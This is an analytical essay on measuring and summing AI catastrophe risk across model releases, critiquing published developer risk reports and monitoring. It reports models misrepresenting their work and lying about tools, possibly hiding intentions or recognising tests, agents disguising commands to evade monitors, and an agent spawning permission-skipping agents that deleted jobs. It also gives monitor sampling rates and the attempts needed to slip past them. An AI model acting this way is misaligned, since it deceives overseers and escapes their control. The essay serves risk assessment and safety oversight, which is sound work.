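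Importance sampling has practical limits too. Steering the activations requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from fairly small models that don't reason at length before answering. They also note that the judge can be wrong, which matters more as the failure rate falls. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce about ten false alarms for every real failure.

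### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI estimates failure rates before a launch by replaying past conversations. Williams and colleagues take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They use the share of bad replies as the forecast and don't extrapolate to rarer events. After the launch, the same graders measure the real rate.

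The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting completed work | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
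| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its GPT-5-series forecasts. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Over a million replies, that is 352 cases instead of the 17 forecast. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low and 7 were too high.

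Across the 20 behaviours, the simulation's forecasts scored about the same as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Those are the important cases for a launch decision, but nobody can identify them until after the launch, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them.

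It is fairer to compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three launches, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall for 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered. Williams and colleagues explain that they registered a set before the launch, but improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts in April 2026, after the launch. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the day after the replacement, so they still made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome.

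Even the rarest of the 20 behaviours occurred about twice in 100,000 replies, so each would almost certainly occur at least once in a million replies, and only the expected count is informative. Like any other count, the method is limited in measuring much rarer harms. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, and cite Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues as models.

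### What if future use is different?

All these calculations assume that the tested queries resemble future ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk. They suggest drawing test queries from earlier use or a small trial release, then repeating the forecast on live queries after launch, when it would be less vulnerable to changes in the queries.

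OpenAI's data provide a partial check. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's, to separate errors caused by changes in the conversations from errors caused by an unrealistic simulation. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Changes in what people asked were therefore a minor problem, at least over the few months between the two samples. They caution that this doesn't show the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities.

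Sheahan and Carroll tested a longer gap by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and comparing the results with recent ChatGPT traffic. The average error was roughly a factor of 3, which is good for such old data. But for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chats contain little of that work, so a forecast based on them can be badly wrong about the uses that have grown most.

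Attackers are a harder problem because they look for the queries that a random sample misses. Finding them may take little effort. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful of Angell and colleagues' 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who sent the original request 25 times would have about a 0.002% chance of success, compared with at least 19% for trying each rewording once.

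Jones and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who don't adapt, and acknowledge that real attackers may. They also point out that testers who search for the worst queries themselves can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Angell and colleagues suggest sampling queries from the output of a particular attack program. That would give a forecast for that program, but not for a new one.

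Even a perfectly chosen sample is less informative if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model notices 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only about ten of 1,000 clean tests provide any evidence about its real failure rate, and the upper limit on that rate is 30% instead of 0.3%. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit very slowly.

OpenAI addresses this by replaying real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. For coding agents, whose behaviour depends on files and network services, the team had a second model imitate the tools' responses. This model was given the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool use, and another model could barely tell the resulting simulations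 from real runs.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 could not easily spot the replayed chats, but a more capable model might spot them. Several of the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave out key steps or learn to hide their intentions. The measured rate would then fall even if the model deceived people just as often.

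## How does risk add up over successive model releases?

The total risk over a series of releases depends mainly on whether each new model brings a new chance of catastrophe or is bound to turn out the same way as the first. Suppose an assessor gives each of 20 planned releases a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding gives 20%, and compounding gives 18.2% if the releases are independent. If one unknown fact determines whether all 20 releases would cause a catastrophe or none would, the total is 1%.

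### Fresh chances and settled facts

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty due to inherent randomness, as in a coin flip, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. This distinction can affect whether risk compounds over time. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month of use. If every month carries an independent 1% chance, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45%. But the 1% may instead express doubt about whether training gave the model harmful goals. If a model with such goals would cause a catastrophe in the first month and any other model never would, the five-year risk is still 1%, no matter how many copies of the model are run.

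However, risk that comes from lack of knowledge can also compound. Suppose a model with good goals gives a disastrous answer to one question in a million, and always to the same questions. Its behaviour isn't random, but users don't know which questions are the bad ones, so each new question is a fresh chance of disaster, and a million different questions carry a 63% risk. Risk compounds less when a safe result on one trial makes a safe result on the next more likely, which is true of a model that is simply harmful or harmless but hardly true of unrelated questions.

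Real releases probably carry both kinds of risk. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a flaw common to all 20 releases, and each release also has its own independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first release then has a total risk of almost exactly 1%, as before. Over all 20, the common flaw counts once and the separate risks count 20 times, so

cumulative risk = 1 − 0.995 × 0.995^20 ≈ 10%.

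A reader who sees only "1% per release" can't tell whether the total risk is 1%, 10% or 18%. The assessor would also need to state how much of that 1% is shared across releases.

The timing of the estimates also matters. An assessor who writes down all 20 figures today may reasonably give every release a 1% risk, even if one unknown fact determines all the outcomes. But if the assessor makes a new estimate before each release, knowing that the earlier ones have caused no catastrophe, each figure is a hazard. Twenty hazards of 1% compound to 18.2%, whatever causes the releases share. If the first release settles a single unknown fact that determines every outcome, the estimates should be 1% for that release and zero for the rest. A developer that repeats "1%" before every release therefore cannot defend a low total by saying that the releases share one unknown.

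### What can safe releases teach?

In a middle case, every release has the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, but nobody knows p. A Beta distribution is a common way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Under Beta(1, 99), the average of p is 1%, the median is 0.7%, and there is a 5% chance that p is above 3%.

The density of the Beta(1, 99) distribution is 99(1 − p)^98. Averaging (1 − p)^n, the chance of n safe releases, over this distribution gives

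∫ 99(1 − p)^(98 + n) dp = 99/(99 + n),

where p runs from 0 to 1. For 20 releases this is 99/119, or 83.2%, and the cumulative risk is 16.8%. The hazard of the next release after n safe ones is 1/(100 + n). It starts at 1% and falls to 1/120, or 0.83%, after 20 safe releases.

The table also includes two distributions with the same average but wider uncertainty, which put more weight on rates near zero and on very high rates.

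| What the assessor believes about p | Cumulative risk over 20 releases | Risk of the next release after 20 safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 18.2% | 1% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 16.8% | 0.83% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 10.7% | 0.33% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 3.5% | 0.05% |
| Either 0 or 100%, with a 1% chance of 100% | 1% | 0 |

The less sure the assessor is of p, the faster the hazard falls with safe releases and the lower the total risk. Beta(1, 99) represents a good deal of confidence, because it is what someone would believe after starting with all rates from 0 to 100% equally likely and then seeing 98 safe releases. Another 20 safe releases barely change that person's estimate.

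All of these calculations treat successive releases as repeated trials of the same thing. That may be fair for small updates to one model, but not if each release is more capable than the last, since the earlier models were safe partly because they could do less. Even if the next release were only 20% riskier than its predecessors, that would undo the fall from 1% to 0.83%.

The safe record that lowered the estimate to 0.83% can instead raise it if models become more capable with each release. Suppose that models become catastrophically dangerous at one of 100 capability levels, each equally likely, and that each release moves up one level. The chance that the first catastrophe comes at any particular release is then 1%, and the total risk over the first 20 releases is the sum of their individual risks, 20%. After 20 safe releases, 80 levels remain, so the next release has a risk of one in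 80, or 1.25%.

In this example, too, a single unknown fact decides every outcome. The total risk is 20% instead of 1% because each release tests only one more rung, so the first release doesn't settle that fact. A shared cause therefore keeps the total low only if early releases would reveal it.

Safe releases can also mislead if a harmful model would behave well until it was capable enough to succeed. Until then, its record would look the same as a harmless model's, so the record couldn't help distinguish the two. Safe releases can still provide evidence about things that carry over to new models, such as whether monitoring works or whether users find unexpected ways to do damage. An assessor who lowers a risk estimate because past releases were safe should say which of these things carry over to the new model.

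### Why a release is a poor unit

Counting releases assumes that each one brings similar exposure, but hours of use can differ enormously. Suppose two models both have a one in ten billion chance of causing a catastrophe per hour of use. A popular model that runs for 100 million hours has a 1% risk over its lifetime, while a specialised one that runs for a million hours has a 0.01% risk.

Old versions also stay in use after new ones appear, so their periods of exposure overlap. Exposure starts before launch because developers use new models internally. A model that caused a catastrophe during internal use might never be released publicly, and a count of public releases would then leave out the worst outcome in the series.

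Some risk does attach to the release itself. New software often fails soon after someone switches it on, and a new model may have a flaw that shows up almost at once. For small risks, it helps to separate the two parts:

risk of a release ≈ s + r × H,

where s is the one-off risk of introducing the model, r is its risk per hour and H is its hours of use. Suppose s is 0.2% and a year's use adds 0.8%. A developer that releases one model a year has an annual risk of about 1%. If the developer replaces the model every month, with the same total use and the same risk per hour, there are twelve one-off risks and the annual figure rises to about 3.2%. A calculation that charged 1% per release would give 11%.

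The same model can also be safe enough for one job and too dangerous for another. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for evaluating deployed language models, therefore assesses the whole system, including its rules for when to look things up, call a larger model or decline to answer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes a similar argument using the example of a model that supports both credit decisions and an internal search tool. It gives each use its own limit on severity-weighted failures per 1,000 requests.

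A release's risk, like any average failure rate, depends on the mix of uses, so an estimate can go out of date when that mix changes, even without a new release. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper on models in safety-critical engineering, warns that drift can invalidate the initial risk assessment and recommends monitoring to detect it.

### Slightly riskier than the last model

Developers often describe a new model's risk by comparing it with the previous model's. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said Anthropic would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. The original text suggested a more general path to keeping risks low, but Anthropic later revised it to say only that it believed significant improvement was achievable for at least the alignment failures it had identified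 in that model. That claim doesn't cover failures that first appear in later models.

A series of such comparisons can hide a large total. Suppose the first release has a 0.1% risk and each of the next 19 is 10% riskier than the one before. The twentieth has a risk of 0.61%, which a developer might still call very low. Each report along the way could truthfully describe a small increase. If the risks compound, the total over the 20 releases is 5.6%, compared with 2.0% if each had stayed at 0.1%.

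Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An absolute limit on each increase can still permit a large total, though. Suppose a rule allows each release to be at most 0.1 percentage points riskier than the last, starting from zero. The first release may then have a risk of 0.1%, the second 0.2% and the twentieth 2%. If each increase is d, the sum of the risks is

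d + 2d + … + nd = d × n(n + 1)/2,

which grows roughly with the square of the number of releases. For 20 releases the sum is 21%, and compounding gives 19%. Someone who added up only the accepted increases would get 2%, which is the risk of the latest model alone.

Comparing a new model with the previous one is still the right way to decide whether to replace the old one. If the old model has a risk of 0.5% a year and the new one 0.4%, switching everyone to the new model reduces the risk, even though the new model is not safe in absolute terms. However, a series of acceptable replacements does not prove that the total risk is acceptable.

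Koessler and colleagues generally favour measuring the added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should be a world without current AI systems, a world with only competitors' systems, or one that also includes the developer's own earlier models. If the baseline rises with every release, the calculation leaves out the risk from earlier models.

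Including competitors' *future* models creates another problem. Suppose five companies each plan a model that would help attackers in the same way, and any one of these models would raise the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%. Each company can say its own model adds no risk because the other four will provide the same help anyway, even though together the companies add two percentage points. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead every company to act recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

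### Limits per release or per year

A limit per release lets the total risk grow with the number of releases. If a developer makes five releases a year and each is allowed a 1% risk, the compounded risk can reach 4.9% a year and 18.2% over four years. A limit of 1% a year would allow 3.9% over four years, regardless of the number of releases. A yearly limit also gives the developer no reason to split one large update into several small ones that each meet the limit, and it can cover internal use and old versions as well as new launches.

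Other industries set limits for several kinds of exposure. Koessler and colleagues cite these examples:

| Activity | Unit | Official limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | flight-hour | 1 in a billion for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| UK nuclear power | plant-year | for the death of a member of the public: above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable |
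| US rocket launches | launch | about 1 in 10,000 for the three main dangers combined |

The rocket limit is the most similar to a limit per model release, and like one, it doesn't cap the annual total. At one in 10,000 per launch, the expected count is 0.01 a year for 100 launches and 0.1 for a thousand. The aviation limit accounts for the length of each flight, but it doesn't cap the annual total either. A fleet that flew ten million hours a year at exactly the permitted rate would expect 0.01 such failures a year, and a fleet ten times as large would expect 0.1. The nuclear limit is annual, but it applies to each plant, so the total can grow with the number of plants. A yearly limit on each AI developer would likewise let the total grow with the number of developers.

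Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period may suit AI companies because it fits the yearly business cycle. But they note that some harms take longer than that, since developing a biological weapon, for instance, may take several years. They add that a shorter period needs a stricter limit because it contains less of the overall risk.

A yearly risk limit can mislead if it counts only harm that occurs within 12 months of a release, because some harms take longer to occur. Suppose each release creates a 1% risk, spread evenly over the following four years. Only 0.25% falls in the first year, so each release would meet a 0.3% limit. But with one release a year, the risks from four releases overlap by the fourth year, and the total for that year reaches about 1%. To avoid this, a yearly limit could count all the future risk created by that year's decisions, or all the harm that might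 occur that year from any model, including earlier ones.

A developer still decides on one release at a time, so a yearly risk limit is useful only if the developer keeps a running total of how much of it earlier decisions have used. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes something similar, a total risk budget with continually updated estimates of how much the datasets, hardware and models use.

The official targets also show how high a 1% risk of catastrophe is. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. If the catastrophe were of that size, even one release a year with a 1% risk would exceed the most permissive of these limits by a factor of 10,000. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify looser limits, and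 that AI's benefits may not be comparable to any other industry's. A developer that relies on this argument has to apply it to the total risk, so the benefits of 20 releases would have to outweigh the risks of all 20.

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophes are much less reliable than the precision of these limits implies. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that they have little empirical evidence behind them and are often experts' best guesses. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, and they recommend that companies rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do. A team that uses the same method for every release may also repeat the same error. If the method gives a risk of 1% per release when the true risk is 10%, the total risk over 20 independent releases is 88% instead of 18%.

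## What cumulative risk can be calculated from published safety reports?

Nobody can calculate the total probability of a catastrophe from the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, because the reports give overall ratings in words, without a probability or time period. Narrower totals are possible where a developer reports both a count and an exposure, such as the number of alerts in a known number of runs. But these totals count alerts, and calculating the number of failures requires knowing how many the monitor missed.

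### What a rating of "low" covers

Anthropic has used nearly the same words for risks of different scope. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of sabotage from the company's deployed models in summer 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4, as "very low, but not completely negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same rating to that one model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave it to the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use.

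Adding the last two ratings would count Opus 4.6 twice. The labels are also coarse. If one model and the whole company get the same label, either that model accounts for nearly all the risk or the label covers a wide range of probabilities.

The February summary gives no period for its ratings. Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months, but that schedule for reassessment doesn't mean each rating covers three to six months of use.

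In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer would reject) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, attributes the change mainly to AISI's 122 runs, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. The new rating covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, including Model 2, an unreleased model that its staff use heavily. AISI's exercise took place from 25 to 28 July, so the rating also reflects evidence gathered after that cutoff.

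The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of its arguments, though they still supported "very low". The higher rating therefore does not mean that Anthropic measured a higher failure rate. This can be a sound way to set a rating. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is 1%. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.06%, which is about six times the argument's figure.

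Even Anthropic's staff can mix up neighbouring risk labels. On 25 June 2026, the company corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the section it summarised.

The February ratings would be hard to add even if they were numbers, because they describe different kinds of events. Anthropic prioritises sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. If sabotage with that effect had a 1% chance of happening, it would add 0.01 percentage points (1% × 1 point) to the probability of catastrophe. Adding the full 1% to the risk of a biological attack would overstate the sabotage's contribution a hundredfold.

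Adding risk estimates from different companies has a similar problem. Anthropic assesses both the "marginal" risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the "absolute" risk if the whole industry had models and practices like its own. If five developers each published an absolute risk of 1%, adding them to get 5% would count an industry-wide risk five times.

### A survey whose lowest answer was "under 50%"

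The evidence behind a rating can also be too coarse for calculating a useful total. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. This is the risk that AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or leads to catastrophe if the AI has dangerous goals. The main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

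This survey question specifies a period, unlike the overall ratings. But if four quarterly surveys each established only that the chance was below 50%, compounding would give an upper limit of 94% for the year. METR suggests adding an option such as "under 1%". If four quarterly answers of "under 1%" were accurate, the chance for the year would be below 4% by the union bound. That would still be the probability that a model could replace a researcher, not the probability of a catastrophe.

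METR also doubts that the answers were accurate. In its own trials with software developers, people misjudged how much AI affected their work. Employees were told at the start of the survey that it would help decide whether to rule out a higher safety level, and Anthropic followed up with five people whose first answers had implied more risk. METR considers the sample size a minor weakness. Sixteen colleagues with experience of the same model would provide less information than sixteen independent observers.

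Another criticism is that the survey asked about full automation, but progress could accelerate dramatically without it if AI carried out all the experiments while people still chose the research direction. A low probability of full automation therefore isn't an upper limit on the total risk.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. In a separate review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) accepted the "very low but not negligible" rating but called several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence again came partly from public use, in this case weeks without a major incident. A lack of reported incidents is good evidence against failures that would quickly become visible, but much weaker evidence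 against slow or hidden ones.

METR describes only one response from Anthropic, an expected correction. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR published one review of the original text and another that assumed Anthropic would fix this error. METR criticizes the "under 50%" option in both.

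### Risk as a product of factors

Anthropic's August report breaks misalignment risk into parts. According to Mowshowitz, it assesses the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, after mitigation. Because this is an expected total, adding the parts is the right method. Mowshowitz accepts the definition but says he doesn't know how anyone would calculate the sum in practice.

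Anthropic divides the harm it covers among three kinds of misalignment, and treats each as a product:

harm from one kind = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated.

Its claims about these factors are verbal:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would mitigation prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | low expected harm | likely |
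| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | very unlikely to exist | somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | low expected harm, with less confidence | likely |

Words like "low" can't be multiplied without a numerical scale. If two probabilities are both "low", their product is 1% when "low" means 10% and 0.01% when it means 1%, so a tenfold difference in the word's meaning produces a hundredfold difference in the result.

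Multiplying is right when every condition must hold for the harm to occur, as long as each factor is measured in the cases where the earlier conditions hold. The third factor, the share of harm that mitigation fails to prevent, also has to be weighted by harm. Suppose nine in ten misaligned episodes would each do 1 unit of harm, of which mitigation prevents 99%, and one in ten would do 100 units, of which it prevents half. The average harm before mitigation is 10.9 units and the average unmitigated share is 5.9%, so their product is 0.64 units. The true average harm after mitigation is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 50, or about 5 units. The product is too low because mitigation prevents a smaller share of the harm in the worst episodes.

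The factors can also share a cause. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. This claim supports both its conclusion that no severe misalignment has gone unnoticed and its conclusion that mitigation would work. Anthropic acknowledges that if the claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. Severe misalignment and failed mitigation would then both become more likely, so multiplying their average probabilities would understate the risk.

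The same problem affects safeguards. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss 1% × 1%, or 0.01% of attacks. But suppose a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause that defeats both. The shared cause accounts for 0.1% of attacks, and each safeguard independently misses about another 0.9%, so

joint misses ≈ 0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.11%.

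This is about eleven times the result for independent safeguards. A third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce it only to 0.10%, because adding safeguards doesn't help when a single cause defeats all of them.

Anthropic had a failure of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their warnings, so no suspicious exchange could reach the usual review. An analyst who gave the classifiers and the review a 1% miss rate each would have calculated that one dangerous exchange in 10,000 gets past both, when every dangerous exchange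 on these platforms would have done so.

The February report came out during this gap and rated the risk of known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic retroactively raised that rating after it found the problem.

The stated exposure in this incident was about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had another model search the saved transcripts. The search flagged 62 that were not from authorised testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If the search had covered every transcript and missed no misuse, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.006% on the share of such people who misuse the model, or three people in a group of 50,000. The real limit is higher, since the search covered only saved transcripts and may have missed some misuse. People are a better unit than exchanges because Anthropic expects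 that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated contact, so one person's exchanges would be far from independent.

A sum of products also leaves out any route to harm that the assessors didn't think of. Anthropic considers eight pathways, such as a model copying itself outside the company or poisoning its successors' training data, and argues that the list is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that having answers to eight foreseen dangers is weak evidence about unforeseen ones, because the same people chose the dangers and prepared the answers. He also notes that the total can't be "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a sum of risks can't be smaller than any of its parts.

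### How many attempts would monitoring catch?

In part of its case for mitigation, Anthropic uses compounding to argue that a model is safe. A misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, and Anthropic needs to catch only one to start investigating. If each attempt has an independent chance of being checked, Anthropic can calculate the chance of checking at least one by putting the share of traffic it checks into the compounding formula in place of the failure rate.

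The result depends heavily on where the attempts happen, because Anthropic samples some kinds of internal traffic much more than others. The table uses the sampling rates that ai.rud.is gives and assumes each attempt is one item of traffic.

| Internal traffic | Share checked | Attempts needed for a 95% chance that at least one is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Model output with extended thinking, from common agent software | 100% | 1 |
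| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Model output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other direct traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | about 15,000 |

An attempt that takes many calls is easier to catch. If a monitor samples each call independently with a probability of 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of checking at least one call out of 100. But that call may look harmless by itself, and the monitor can also miss misbehaviour in the calls it checks.

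All the cyber incidents that led to the higher August rating happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to ai.rud.is. The earliest incident Anthropic disclosed to the office of US Rep. Casar went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

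The formula also fails if none of the attempts are monitored. In one case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that could skip permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. The chance that monitoring would catch these agents was zero at every step, so more attempts would not have increased it.

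Anthropic restricts this argument to reversible threats other than deliberate underperformance. For an irreversible failure, such as a model copying its weights to an outside computer, catching a later attempt does not help if an earlier one succeeded.

### Why alerts are not a failure count

OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents, and reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of runs. If the exact number were 50 million, that would be one alert per 50,000 runs. The number of actual failures could be much higher or lower, since some alerts are false and some failures produce no alert:

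failures = alerts × share of alerts that are real / share of failures that cause an alert.

If half of 1,000 alerts are real and the monitor catches 80% of failures, there were 625 failures. If 90% are real and it catches only 10%, there were 9,000. Both estimates assume one alert per failure. They would be too high if several alerts came from one episode, just as splitting one line of activity into separate actions increased AISI's count.

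OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, as well as others. That is encouraging, but employees and monitors probably both detect the obvious failures. If they also miss the same failures, their agreement makes the monitor look more sensitive than it is.

The monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. If the remaining traffic amounts to 0.1% of 50 million runs, 50,000 runs were not monitored, mostly in custom or local setups. If 2% of those runs contained a failure, they would add 1,000 failures, as many as all the moderate alerts. The failure rate from monitored runs may not apply to them, because setups unusual enough to escape monitoring may also differ in how often their agents misbehave.

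The alerts also cover behaviour of varying seriousness. OpenAI's examples of misbehaviour include agents that disguised commands to get past monitors and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet. We can learn little about the chance of a catastrophe from a count of recurring problems like these. OpenAI would need a separate rate for catastrophes.

OpenAI found no real cases of sabotage or scheming in 50 million runs. If its monitor would have caught every case, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about one in 17 million runs. If the monitor would have caught only one in ten, the limit would be about one in 1.7 million, and at that rate another 50 million runs would produce about 30 cases. Nobody knows what share the monitor would catch if a model were trying to avoid detection, so neither limit is reliable for this most worrying kind of failure.

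Anthropic's filtering system sends about 50 runs a week to human reviewers. This number is hard to interpret as a rate of misbehavior because it also depends on the sampling and filtering. If Anthropic checked more traffic, the number could rise without any change in the agents.

### Combining scenarios when estimates are rough

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce absolute estimates without false precision. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how a series of events could lead to an accident. In the AI version, an assessor traces how a model's abilities, knowledge or access could lead to harm in society. The assessor assigns each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band, often an order of magnitude wide, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook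 then combines the estimates in a report card, which can also group them by type of risk.

When safety reports give probabilities as ranges, any total calculated from them must also be a range. For example, if ten scenarios each have a probability between 0.01% and 0.1% over the same period, the expected number that occur is between 0.001 and 0.01. The chance of at least one occurring is at most 1%, by the union bound, but it could be as low as 0.01% if each probability is at the bottom of its range and a single cause produces all ten.

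Including severity widens the range further. If a scenario has a probability between 0.01% and 0.1% and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is between 0.1 and 10.

To account for dependence, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to look for pairs of features that are more dangerous together, such as knowledge of computer security and access to a sensitive network. Assessors also consider accrual, in which small harms add up through mass use, and correlation, in which many organisations adopt similar models and suffer the same fault. For events that affect several scenarios, the researchers suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that give the probability of each event depending on the events that lead to it. In such a network, the setting that disabled both Anthropic's classifiers and their logs would be one event with arrows to two safeguards.

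The method's categories overlap on purpose so that assessors are less likely to miss a danger. If the same accident appears in two scenarios, adding their risks counts it twice, but the sum is still a valid upper limit for the listed scenarios. The researchers favour broad coverage over detailed analysis of a few dangers, which reduces the number of missing scenarios but can't eliminate them.

This framework would let assessors calculate a total because it requires estimates of likelihood and severity, which verbal ratings leave vague, but it can't make those estimates accurate. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that nobody can break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as engineers often can with a power system to calculate its reliability.

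### Do disclosure rules require a total?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, doesn't include a total for risk over time. The framework covers California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It assigns capabilities to risk tiers, then decides for each model whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

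The framework's procedures for analysing and accepting risk do not add up the residual risks of successive models or limit their total over a year. The framework reflects one developer's interpretation of the EU code, so it is only indirect evidence of what the code requires. If that interpretation is correct, a developer could comply with the code at every release while its cumulative risk kept growing.

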